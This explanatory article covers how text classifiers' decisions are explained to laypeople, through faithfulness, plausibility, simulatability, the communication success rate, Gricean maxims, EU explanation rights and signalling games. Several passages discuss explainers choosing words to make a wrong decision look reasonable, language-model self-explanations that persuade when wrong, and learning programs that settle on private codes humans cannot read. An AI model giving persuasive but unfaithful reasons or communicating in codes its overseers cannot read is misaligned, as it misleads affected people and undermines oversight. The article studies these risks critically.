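# Explaining a text classifier's decision to a layperson: explanation as communication

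## What does it mean to treat an explanation as a message?

A text classifier is a computer program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, or business news or world news. People affected by a label often want to know the reason for it, and a good deal of research on artificial intelligence concerns how to explain it to them. Some of that research treats an explanation as a message from one party to another, which succeeds only if it conveys the decision to the receiver.

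Film reviews are standard test material in this field. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) discusses a real review whose writer wonders, fifteen minutes into a film, whether to leave the theatre, go to sleep or keep watching in case something good turns up. The reviewer stays to the end, concludes "what a waste of time", and adds that perhaps the trouble is that they are no longer five years old. The classifier scores each review from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and it gave this one 0.01. Suppose the reviewer, who has no technical training, sees the label "negative" and asks why.

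The stakes are low for a film review, but the same question arises after a loan refusal. Burkart and Huber (2020) remark in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* that probably nobody asks for a detailed explanation when a bank approves a loan, but that the reasons become interesting after a rejection.

The classifier contains no list of reasons that anyone could look up. Jain and Wallace's classifier is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose settings a training procedure adjusts until the outputs match the labels on thousands of example texts. The network turns every word into a list of numbers (a word vector) and combines these lists until a single number remains. An engineer could print out all these numbers for the author. The printout would be complete and accurate, but the author would learn nothing about the review from even the most important number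 in it. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) shows how little such numbers mean even to specialists. The researchers set single positions in the word vectors to zero and measured how much performance fell on a range of language tasks. In one widely used set of vectors, position 31 mattered far more than any other on almost every task, and its size loosely tracked how common a word is. When they removed that position and retrained the network, position 26 took over the same role. When they removed both, performance did not drop.

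### Who sends what to whom

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) adopts a description of explanation as a three-part relation in which "someone explains something to someone". *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) names each part. The thing to explain is the classifier's decision, here the label "negative". The explainer is the person or program that produces the explanation, either built into the classifier or applied to it afterwards from outside. The recipient is the layperson, who has no technical knowledge of the classifier. The message is what the explainer sends to the layperson.

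The word "layperson" can mislead, because many experiments involve no person. Treviso and Martins mostly used a very simple program that takes a handful of words and outputs a label, and they used human readers for a smaller set of texts.

A message can be as short as a few words picked out of the review, say "waste" and "time". Researchers call this a rationale or a highlight. Wiegreffe and Marasović note an objection that "rationale" suggests a human-like intention behind the choice of words, but both terms remain in use. An attribution is more detailed. It gives every word in the review a score for how much that word influenced the output, by some technical definition of influence. An explainer can turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping only the few highest-scoring words, which probably helps a reader without training. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust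 You?*, point out that nobody can follow a decision based on hundreds of features, even when every weight is shown.

Other messages go beyond the wording of the review. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, built a classifier that compares each new review with 40 stored reference cases for each label and adopts the label of the closest one. Its message includes that closest case, so our reviewer might see another bored cinema-goer's complaint. Hase and Bansal also tested a message that shows the review being edited one word at a time until the label changes. Finally, the explainer can write out its reasons in sentences. It might say that the reviewer regrets the time spent and that the remark about being five implies the film is childish. Free text has the advantage over highlighting here because the review never states that implication. When the language model that chose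 the label also writes the reasons, the result is a self-explanation.

Highlights and attributions both require some technique for finding the words that matter, and four techniques come up again and again:

- Gradient methods calculate how sharply the output would move if the numbers representing a word changed by a tiny amount.
- Erasure methods delete a word, run the classifier again and record how far the output moves.
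- Attention methods read off the weights that some networks compute in normal operation, which set how much each word contributes to the network's internal summary of the text.
- LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of the review with words missing, collects the classifier's output for each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum of words that imitates the classifier on texts close to the original.

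These techniques measure different things, and they can point to different words. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015), the simplest network correctly classified the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative. Yet the gradient scores highlighted only the clause about the interesting plot, not "I hate the movie".

### Faithful, plausible, simulatable

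One of these messages can be a good explanation in several senses, and much of the confusion in the field comes from conflating them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two of them. Plausibility is how convincing or sensible an explanation seems to a person. Faithfulness is how accurately it represents the model's decision process.

The film review shows how much the two can differ. In Jain and Wallace's network, the attention weights stressed "waste", which almost anyone would accept as the reason for a negative label. Jain and Wallace then searched for different weights, keeping the rest of the network unchanged, and found a set that stressed "was" and still gave 0.01. They point out that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible. The author would find the first highlight convincing and the second absurd, but neither reaction is evidence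 about what happened inside the network. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) reports separate tests on text classifiers and concludes more mildly that attention predicts the importance of words "noisily" and is not a fail-safe indicator.

Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. They also argue that researchers cannot measure faithfulness by asking people, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, which can disagree from one task or model to the next. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

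Simulatability is how well a recipient, called the simulator, can predict a model's outputs with the help of explanations. The simulator can be a person or another model, and it doesn't need to look inside the model it is predicting. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two ways to test simulatability.

In forward simulation, people see an input with an explanation and predict the model's output. The right answer is whatever the model produced, even if the model was wrong. If the classifier had mistakenly called our review positive, "positive" would be the right answer.

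In counterfactual simulation, people see the input, the output and the explanation, then answer a question about changing the input. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally asked what someone would have to change in the input to get a different output, though they allowed for "related variants". Hase and Bansal instead changed the input themselves and asked people to predict the new output, which was easier to do at scale than collecting creative edits. The term now usually refers to their version, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). For the film review, an experimenter might replace "what a waste of time" with "what a way to spend an evening" and ask whether the label stays negative. Someone who has learned that "waste" drove the decision has some basis for an answer. The forward test is easier to pass for the wrong reason, because anyone can read the review, see that the reviewer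 hated the film, and answer "negative" without reading the explanation.

### The claim, and the trouble with it

Treviso and Martins built on forward simulation and removed that shortcut. In their text-classification experiments, the layperson sees only the message, not the review, and must name the label from it. Their central claim is that explaining a decision is closely tied to communicating its grounds in terms a human can understand, so an explanation should be judged by whether it communicates the decision to its recipient. The communication success rate (CSR) measures this as the share of cases in which the layperson, given the message, names the label the classifier chose.

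The proposal is attractive because successes are easy to count, while faithfulness cannot be observed directly. The same count also works for gradients, erasure, attention or a person highlighting words. The proposal also penalises failures that matter to recipients. If the explainer for "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" sends only the words about the interesting plot, a layperson will answer "positive", and the message has failed even if the gradients are correct. Treviso and Martins complain that most earlier schemes for comparing explanations relied on correlations and counterfactual simulation, and so did not address the practical goal of telling a human user something.

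However, the person who wrote the film review already knows the label and asked why the classifier chose it. CSR measures whether someone who hasn't seen the label can work it out from the explanation. Treviso and Martins treat success at this as a sign that the explanation answers the reviewer's question, but it can mislead in several ways.

A message can convey the label without giving any reason for it. An explainer that sent only the word "negative" would score perfectly. The problem is less obvious when the explainer and layperson are both programs that learn together, because they might settle on a code in which, say, "film" means negative and "movie" means positive. Treviso and Martins call this a trivial protocol and took precautions against it. The worry extends beyond classifiers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which concerns programs that put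 a model's internal states into words, describes the possibility of a text that another program can decode but no human can read.

A message can also help its recipient while being false about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations, distrust the silly ones, and make better decisions, although every highlight misstates what the classifier relied on. They conclude that user performance is unrelated to faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), however, reports the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness, in which the predictor has to be a human or a language model acting as judge. The connection seems to depend on what the recipient has to predict. It helps to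 know something true about how the classifier works when predicting how it will treat an altered review, but a hint is enough to name the label of the review that the message came from, which is all that CSR requires.

Treating an explanation as a message also raises the problem of persuasion. Suppose again that the classifier had wrongly called the review positive, and that the explainer sent "worth", "watching" and "kid", all of which the review contains. A layperson might well answer "positive", and the communication would count as a success. The score would be the same whether those words had really misled the classifier or the explainer had picked them to make a bad decision look reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg take the second possibility seriously enough to call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*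 (2020). The problem is worse when the reasons are written out. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people often found a language model's self-explanations persuasive even when its prediction was incorrect.

The criterion can also give a low score to a message that is true and valuable. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in an old collection of internet discussions. It classified 94% of held-out texts correctly, but LIME showed that it used words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A person who received only the word "Posting" would have no reason to choose either label, so the communication would fail, even though the classifier's use of that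 word is what anyone deciding whether to rely on the classifier most needs to know. A program in the layperson's role, trained on enough of the explainer's messages, would learn to associate "Posting" with atheism and succeed nearly every time.

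## What does a layperson need in order to understand a decision?

Philosophers and psychologists have studied how people explain decisions to one another. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on the subject and complained that researchers in explainable AI mostly rely on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good. Miller also argues that the experts who best understand a model are poorly placed to judge whether an explanation of it is useful to anyone else.

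### Contrast, selection and prior knowledge

People who ask why something happened usually expected something else. Researchers call what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil, and a complete why-question asks why the fact occurred rather than the foil. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. A user asks why it labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle", and it answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The user then objects that an octopus can have eight legs too. Leg count no longer separates the two animals, so the right answer is that the program only classifies arthropods. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* gives an everyday example in which Elmo's thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea.

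If the reviewer in our film example expected the label "positive", pointing to the phrase "what a waste of time" is a reasonable way to explain why the classifier didn't choose it. But the reviewer ended by wondering whether the fault was their own, and may have expected a label such as "mixed". In that case, the explanation is that the classifier has only two labels to choose from, which no word in the review can show.

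The foil, meaning the label the person expected instead, matters more when there are more labels. Suppose a news classifier files an article about the takeover of a chipmaker under "business". An editor who wonders why it isn't under "technology" needs to hear about words like "shares" and "bid". If the editor wonders why it isn't under "sport", almost any word in the article would explain the decision. A list of the highest-scoring words would give the same explanation in both cases.

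Contrast can also make the explainer's job easier. *Explainable AI* (2017) reports the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that an explainer who knows the foil only has to find the difference between two cases, and needn't know every cause of either. But people often leave the foil unspoken. Miller suggests using the normal case as the foil when this happens, so that a patient who asks about a glaucoma diagnosis hears how their results differ from those of typical people without it.

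People rarely expect a complete list of causes either. They pick out one or two, often the abnormal ones. This seems to favour a short rationale over a score for every word, but an experiment that Miller describes suggests that leaving out causes can make a system harder to understand. Kulesza and colleagues gave users of a song recommender explanations that varied in how correct they were and in how many of the underlying causes they covered. Users who got correct and complete explanations formed the most accurate idea of how the recommender worked, though this took more effort. Completeness helped more than correctness, but complete explanations that were partly incorrect reduced trust. Users liked correct but incomplete explanations least, and asked for more clarification. A two-word rationale is at best correct but incomplete. It may explain one label and still leave the reader with a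 poor idea of what the classifier will do next time.

Statistics alone rarely satisfy people. If a layperson hears that the word "Posting" appeared almost only in the atheism class of the training texts used by Ribeiro and colleagues, they will want to know why atheists would write it more often than Christians. Miller reads the research as showing that a statistical generalisation works as an explanation only when it is accompanied by its cause.

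A good explanation also depends on what the listener already knows. In another experiment from Miller's survey, Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. The report covered both George's character and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then told a partner why George did it. Some participants believed that the partner already knew about George, some that the partner knew about the circumstances, and some that the partner knew about neither. Participants tended to name a single abnormal cause that they thought the partner hadn't heard of.

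This finding raises a problem for the communication success rate. In Treviso and Martins' experiments, the layperson hasn't read the review, so the most useful message is its most obviously negative phrase. The review's author already knows that phrase is negative, but doesn't know how the classifier treated the rest, such as whether the closing joke about being five counted for or against the film. The author could therefore learn almost nothing from a message that is ideal for the layperson.

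### Four rules of conversation

The psychologist Denis Hilton, whose model Miller adopts, divides explaining into two stages. The explainer works out the causes, then conveys them to someone to close a gap in that person's knowledge. The second stage is a conversation, so Hilton expects it to follow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation, which Grice called maxims and sorted under four headings.

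- **Quality.** Don't say what you believe to be false, or what you lack the evidence for. An explainer that names "waste" only because it has the largest attention weight is on thin ice here, since Jain and Wallace found other weights that stressed "was" and produced the same score.
- **Quantity.** Say as much as the listener needs and no more. "Time" is too little for anyone. A score for every word in the review is too much.
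- **Relation.** Be relevant. If the author is asking why the joke at the end didn't soften the verdict, "waste" may be a true answer to some other question.
- **Manner.** Be clear, unambiguous, brief and orderly. "Position 31 of the word vector" is obscure. "Waste" by itself is ambiguous, because a review that calls a film "not a waste of time" contains it too.

CSR detects some breaches of these maxims. A layperson who receives only "time", or a word that fits both labels, will often guess wrong. CSR doesn't detect a breach of quality if the false reason points to the right label. It also doesn't detect irrelevance of the kind in the example above, because everyone in the experiment has the same question.

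Grice also observed that listeners read meaning into departures from the maxims. A guest who is asked about the food at a party and replies "Well, it was certainly healthy" has said nothing bad about it, but everybody understands that the guest didn't like it. Listeners can also read meaning into what is left out. An author who is shown only the words "waste" and "time" may conclude that the joke made no difference, since a cooperative person would have mentioned it. That conclusion is unfounded if the program always prints just its two top-scoring words. This is one of several ways people read more into highlighted words than the method supports.

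### Disputing, debugging and taking advice

Which information is relevant also depends on what the recipient wants to do. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg describe three uses for highlighted words.

Someone who disputes a decision can object that the model wrongly ignored words outside the highlight, or that the highlighted words don't support the label. A reviewer, for example, might say that the classifier missed a joke. A developer debugging the classifier wants to know whether it used the wrong part of the text or assigned the wrong label based on the right part, because the two faults need different repairs. Someone who takes advice from the classifier, such as a cinema manager with a thousand unread reviews, doesn't know the correct label. The manager can accept the label and learn from the highlight which parts of a review matter,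 or can check the highlight against common sense and trust the classifier less if it has marked only punctuation.

All three uses fail if the highlight is false. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A classifier wrongly labels it negative because it learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the label to positive. The explainer, which has learned to imitate the reasons people give, highlights "disappointed". A layperson who sees that word will correctly guess that the classifier chose "negative", so the communication succeeds. But the reviewer will argue about the wrong word, the developer will look for a fault in how the classifier handles disappointment, and the manager will see nothing suspicious.

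Hind, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *TED*, divide the recipients of explanations by role into people who make decisions with a system's help, people whom the decisions affect, regulators, and the system's builders. In their view, affected people, such as loan applicants, want to know whether they were treated fairly and what they could change to get a different result. They see this group as the least tolerant of complexity and in need of simple reasons without industry terms or formulas. They doubt that anyone can produce a meaningful explanation without knowing something about its recipient.

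Hind and colleagues also expect an explanation to increase trust in the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg disagree. They accept that an explainer may want to persuade, but point out that the recipient wants to understand how the decision was made, not to be persuaded of it, even when it is correct. Their view is stronger, at least for disputes, because a reviewer who believes the label is wrong gains nothing by being talked out of the complaint.

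### How much is an explanation worth?

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, turn these ideas into a mathematical model. The listener knows that something happened but not what caused it, and gives each possible causal story a probability. The listener also has a decision to make, and how well it turns out depends on which story is true. The model has three characters:

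- The literal listener takes "because of X" to mean that X was a cause, discards every story in which it wasn't, and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they again add to 100%.
- The speaker predicts what the literal listener would do after each possible message, and chooses the message with the best result for the listener, minus a cost for messages that are long or hard to follow.
- The pragmatic listener asks why the speaker chose this message over the others, and gives more weight to the stories in which a helpful speaker would have chosen it.

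An explanation's goodness is the result the pragmatic listener can expect after hearing it, minus the result the same listener could have expected without it, with both results calculated for the true story. A positive number means the explanation helped, zero means it made no difference, and a negative number means giving no explanation would have been better.

Harding and colleagues' main example is a thatched house that burns down during a drought. Bob, a neighbour, knows about the thatch and the drought but not which of them causes fires. The fire needed both. Alice can truthfully tell him "because of the thatch" or "because of the drought", and either answer rules out one of the four explanations he considers possible. But Bob is thinking of replacing his own thatched roof, so the thatch is the more useful cause to name.

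The film review can show how a true explanation does harm. Suppose its author thinks the label is too harsh and wants to change it by editing the review. The author suspects two passages, the phrase "what a waste of time" and the joke about being five, and considers three possible explanations. There is a 50% chance that the phrase alone produced the label, a 40% chance that the joke alone did, and a 10% chance that either was enough, in which case the label will change only if both are cut. The author gains 10 points if the label changes, but loses 1 point for cutting one passage or 4 for cutting both, because little of the review would remain.

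| What the author cuts | Phrase alone (50%) | Joke alone (40%) | Either was enough (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| The joke | −1 | 9 | −1 |
| Both | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Without an explanation, the author cuts both the phrase and the joke, because that is worth 6 points on average. Cutting only the phrase is worth 4 (9 half the time and −1 the other half), and cutting only the joke is worth 3.

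Now the explainer says that the label was negative because of the phrase. This is true in both the first story and the last, since Harding and colleagues count each of two sufficient causes as a cause. The literal listener discards the middle story, which leaves the first with a probability of 83% and the last with 17%. Cutting only the phrase now earns about 7.3 points on average, so the author does that. If the phrase alone was responsible, the author gets 9 points instead of 6, and the goodness of the explanation is +3. If either passage was enough, the label stays negative and the author gets −1 instead of 6, so the goodness is −7 even though the explanation was true.

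An explainer who says only that the label was negative "because of something you wrote" is also telling the truth, but the statement is true in all three stories, so the author learns nothing from it. The author cuts both passages as before, so the goodness is zero.

The pragmatic listener reasons that a helpful speaker who knew that either passage was enough would not have named just one, because that would lead the author to make a useless cut. The listener therefore concludes that the phrase alone was responsible and cuts it with complete confidence. If the speaker is in fact a program that names whichever passage has the highest score, the listener still loses 7 points. Harding and colleagues assume in their examples that the speaker knows the true causes and cares only about helping the listener. Many explainers for text classifiers meet neither condition, and they can mislead a listener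 who is good at ordinary conversation more than one who is not.

If the author only had to name the label, as in Treviso and Martins' test, every message would have a goodness of zero, because the author already knows the label. Harding and colleagues propose a general-purpose substitute, the manipulation game, for cases where the speaker doesn't know what decision the listener faces. It scores listeners on choosing the one thing to change that would alter the outcome. This is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's original counterfactual test, and it suits our author better than guessing the label does.

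### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. An Austrian customer requested this information after a mobile phone operator refused them a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated their credit as too weak. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, as case C-203/22. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on its judgment of 27 February 2025, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The purpose is to let the customer understand and challenge the decision.

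The Court held that handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible. It suggested telling people how far different data would have led to a different result, which is in effect a contrastive explanation. The judgment requires a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", as quoted by the German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen. This requirement is close to Grice's maxims of quantity and manner, while the words "actually applied" require faithfulness, so a company can't rely on a plausible story that happens to match the outcome. If it claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

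Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to an explanation of some decisions made using the high-risk AI systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those for sorting job applications or rating creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from whoever used the system, covering the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right might apply to the rejection of a job application, but it would not apply to the classification of a film review.

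It is not entirely clear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, an annotated copy of the original text, gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the main rules for Annex III systems, in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, now start on 2 December 2027. According to another firm's guide, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), the general date of 2 August 2026 still stands. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since August. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a company could argue that until December 2027 there are no high-risk systems for the right to cover.

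The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes closest to covering ordinary text classification. When a platform removes or demotes a user's post, or suspends the account, Article 17 requires it to send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts the platform relied on, the law or platform rule it applied and why the post breaks it, any use of automation, and how to appeal. It must be easy to understand and precise enough for the user to appeal effectively. Platforms don't have to send one to spammers who post deceptive bulk advertising. Article 17 treats the user as someone who may dispute the decision and so needs to know which rule was applied, but it doesn't expressly require the platform to say which words the classifier reacted to.

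### What developers write when a policy tells them to explain

Software developers often have to write the explanations that all these rules require. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested how well developers do it. Their 194 participants were students on a graduate course about building machine-learning products. Most had worked with data or software before, 63% of them as data scientists in internships, research or jobs. They were given an imaginary low-cost device that photographs the eye and rates diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from 0 to 4. Each spent about eight hours writing general documentation for the device and an explanation of a single diagnosis.

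In the first experiment, 124 participants received a policy as guidance. Some got a one-sentence request for plain-language documentation and clear explanations, and others also got a detailed list of requirements. The researchers also varied whether the policy included a purpose, such as preserving people's dignity. None of this made much difference. In the second experiment, the researchers gave 70 participants the detailed policy, told them to write for nurses and patients, and graded them on whether they complied.

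Grading raised compliance with most of the requirements but did little for clarity. The researchers judged that 88% of the solutions would probably make no sense to a reader without expertise in machine learning. For explanations of single diagnoses, the figure was 87.7% in the first experiment and 85.7% in the second. In the first experiment, almost all of these explanations marked regions on the picture of the eye, but nearly half didn't explain them. One participant printed the influence scores for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. The policy required an eighth-grade reading level, which a standard readability formula can check, and only four explanations of single diagnoses met this requirement. Even with grading, only 20% of participants reported which personal data the device had used, information the Court of Justice said the Austrian customer was entitled to know.

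The researchers made these judgments themselves. They had interviewed patients and medical professionals but did not show the explanations to any, so real patients might have coped better or worse. The participants were students without access to doctors, and they were explaining a picture rather than a text. But the readability scores don't depend on anyone's opinion, and the participants' own reflections support the same conclusion. Almost all of them said they found it difficult to write clearly, and one thought engineers should spend their time "working on actual systems" instead.

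A few explanations did well. One told the patient the name of the condition, said that it could lead to blindness, and advised seeing a specialist urgently. It didn't need to describe the model to do this. Even the successful explanations contained more than the medical professionals wanted. For example, they taught the patient how to read the marked-up picture, when they could have left the picture out or shown eyes at different stages of the disease for comparison. The developers followed the maxim of quality reasonably well but had little sense of quantity or relation.

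### Is it better not to explain?

In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) doubt that better writing would solve the problem. They ask why the law makes judges and officials give reasons, and find four purposes. Having to give reasons makes them decide more carefully, helps people contest decisions, and respects the people on both sides as capable of reasoning. It also strengthens the decision-maker's authority, because people accept a decision more readily when they have heard the reasons for it.

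Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that explanations of AI decisions to the public largely fail at the first three. A classifier doesn't become more careful because someone will later ask for reasons. Techniques such as LIME yield clues that an expert has to interpret, which is little help to someone preparing an appeal. A machine has no human agency for the law to respect, and they question whether its reasons can show respect for the person affected. They think AI explanations serve the remaining function, authority, too well. Language models can produce coherent reasons for wrong answers, and the paper cites research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. They conclude that a right to explanation could in some cases do people more harm than good.

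The person asking for an explanation and the person giving it often want different things. A refused loan applicant asks for reasons in order to overturn the decision, but the lender may prefer to keep them vague. This is a serious problem for any theory that treats explanation as cooperative conversation. Grice's maxims describe people who are trying to help each other, and the speaker in Harding and colleagues' account is also trying to help the listener.

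Most of these objections can be answered. Criticism can still influence the people who build and use a classifier. A developer who finds a fault before release, such as the reliance on "Posting", can improve later decisions. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that this kind of influence is possible but expect it to be small. Article 86 addresses decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of a system's output, so there may still be a human official who can be made to think harder. On appeals, the Court of Justice ruled two years after their paper and didn't ask for the raw output of an explanation technique. A customer who learns that a different income would have changed the result can use that information without knowing what LIME is.

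The worry about authority is harder to answer. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues admit that they have no alternative, and a refusal without reasons would leave the applicant with even less to argue about. But their objection holds wherever the recipient can't tell a true reason from a merely convincing one. The Austrian customer could at least ask a regulator or a court to check the explanation, whereas a film reviewer who is given the word "waste" as an explanation has no way to check it.

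## How does the game between classifier, explainer and layperson work?

Treviso and Martins took the idea for their framework from the philosopher David Lewis's analysis of signalling games in his 1969 book *Convention*. In these games, a sender knows a fact that a receiver needs. The sender gives a signal, the receiver acts on it, and both benefit if the action suits the fact.

*Convention for One* (2026) gives an everyday example with only one person. Kate has to take a pill well before breakfast, so she takes it during the night if she wakes up, but later can't remember whether she did. She starts turning the bottle upside down after taking the pill. The sender is Kate at night and the receiver is Kate in the morning. There are two possible facts (pill taken or not), two signals (bottle upside down or upright) and two acts (skip the pill or take it). The system works because Kate uses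 the signals consistently, and it would work just as well if she swapped their meanings. If she left the bottle upright every night, she would learn nothing from it and could only do whatever was usually right.

Lewis used such games to explain how words can have meanings. People can't have settled the meanings at a meeting because they would have had no language in which to discuss them, as Bertrand Russell remarked in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). Lewis argued that a convention needs no agreement. It lasts as long as everyone expects the others to follow it and prefers to follow it if they do. The private codes that programs can develop when they learn together are conventions of this kind, as Denamganaï (2026) notes in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*.

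### One round of the game

In Treviso and Martins' version, the fact is the label that the classifier chose, the signal is the explanation, and the act is to name a label. They call the classifier C, the explainer E and the layperson L. For a text x, one round has four steps:

1. The classifier reads the text and outputs a label, C(x).
2. The explainer receives the text and the label. It may also receive h, the numbers that the classifier computed internally on the way to the label. From these it produces a message, m = E(x, C(x), h).
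3. The layperson receives m and outputs a label, L(m).
4. The round succeeds if L(m) is the same as C(x).

For our film review, C(x) is "negative" and m might be the words "waste" and "time".

CSR is the share of rounds that succeed. For N texts, numbered from 1 to N, the formula is:

CSR = (1/N) × Σ [L(mₙ) = C(xₙ)]

The square bracket equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't, and Σ adds up these values over all N texts. Here is an example with five reviews.

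| Review | Classifier | Layperson | True label | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | succeeds |
| 2 | + | − | + | fails |
| 3 | − | − | − | succeeds |
| 4 | − | − | + | succeeds |
| 5 | + | + | − | succeeds |

The layperson names the classifier's label for four of the five reviews, so the CSR is 80%. The classifier is right about three reviews, an accuracy of 60%, and the layperson is right about two, an accuracy of 40%.

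The classifier gets reviews 4 and 5 wrong, and the layperson repeats both mistakes. These rounds still count as successes, because the layperson is trying to guess what the classifier decided, not what the reviewer thought. If the layperson had correctly guessed that review 4 was positive, their accuracy would have risen from 2/5 to 3/5, but CSR would have fallen from 4/5 to 3/5.

A CSR of 80% isn't necessarily good. The classifier labeled three of the five reviews positive, so a layperson who ignored the messages and always answered "positive" would score 60%. For comparison, Treviso and Martins included an explainer that sends words picked at random. They also warn that CSR is only useful for comparing explainers of the same classifier. One classifier's decisions may be easier to guess than another's.

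The score also needs careful interpretation when people do the explaining. Treviso and Martins took human highlights from an existing collection, whose contributors had marked the words that justified the correct label, rather than explaining a classifier's decision. For these highlights, CSR equals the layperson's accuracy by definition.

How much a message must convey depends on the alternatives the receiver is choosing between. Denamganaï studied a pair of programs in which one describes a language model's internal state in English and the other reconstructs the state from the description. With the second program as judge, true descriptions beat descriptions of other states in all 320 comparisons. But when the rival was the true description with one claim made false, the true description won only about 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The layperson in Treviso and Martins' game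 usually has an easier choice, because most of the game's text-classification tasks have just two labels, so a hint can be enough. Treviso and Martins describe communication success as a criterion for how plausible an explanation is, which is a more modest claim than calling it a criterion for faithfulness.

### Short messages and a simple reader

Treviso and Martins restrict messages to words taken from the text, in no particular order. Computer scientists call this a bag of words. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, describe it as a list showing how many times each word in the vocabulary occurs. Many of the explainers sent a fixed number of words, such as five for single sentences from film reviews (19 words on average) and ten for full reviews (280 words on average).

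The messages are short so that the recipient can take them in easily. Discarding the word order loses more information, since "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" become the same message, but it prevents an explainer from hiding a code in that order.

A linear model usually plays the layperson. When there are two labels, it needs only one weight for each word, and it adds up the weights of the words it receives. If "waste" has a weight of −2 and "time" a weight of −0.1, the message "waste, time" adds up to −2.1, and the answer is "negative".

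A linear model can't take account of how words combine, so it will always misclassify at least one of the reviews "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad", though any reader of English would get them all right. The word "not" would need a negative weight to make "not good" negative and a positive weight to make "not bad" positive. Treviso and Martins chose such a weak model as the layperson on purpose. They wanted to encourage messages simple enough for it to learn from, and they reasoned that a more powerful layperson could do well even with bad explanations.

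Treviso and Martins train the layperson, a linear model that starts with no information about what words mean. They run the classifier on a set of training texts and have the explainer produce a message about each decision. Then they adjust the layperson's weights to predict the classifier's labels from the messages as accurately as possible. They train a separate layperson for each explainer and measure CSR on texts that weren't used in training. For full film reviews, each layperson is trained on more than 20,000 messages from its explainer, each paired with the classifier's label.

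A real layperson gets no such training and has to rely on what the words ordinarily mean. A trained program's score therefore measures how much the messages reveal to a simple reader who has had long practice with this explainer, while a person's score measures how much they reveal to someone without that practice. The word "Posting", for example, would help only the program. Treviso and Martins showed their human readers each message as a shuffled cloud of words. They also tried training an explainer and a layperson together, which risks producing a trivial protocol. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) describes a hypothetical one in which the explainer sends a full stop for positive texts and a comma for negative ones.

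### Why longer isn't better

In Treviso and Martins' tests, CSR rose with the number of words in the message up to a point and then fell. Part of the reason may be that extra words pull the layperson's sum in the wrong direction.

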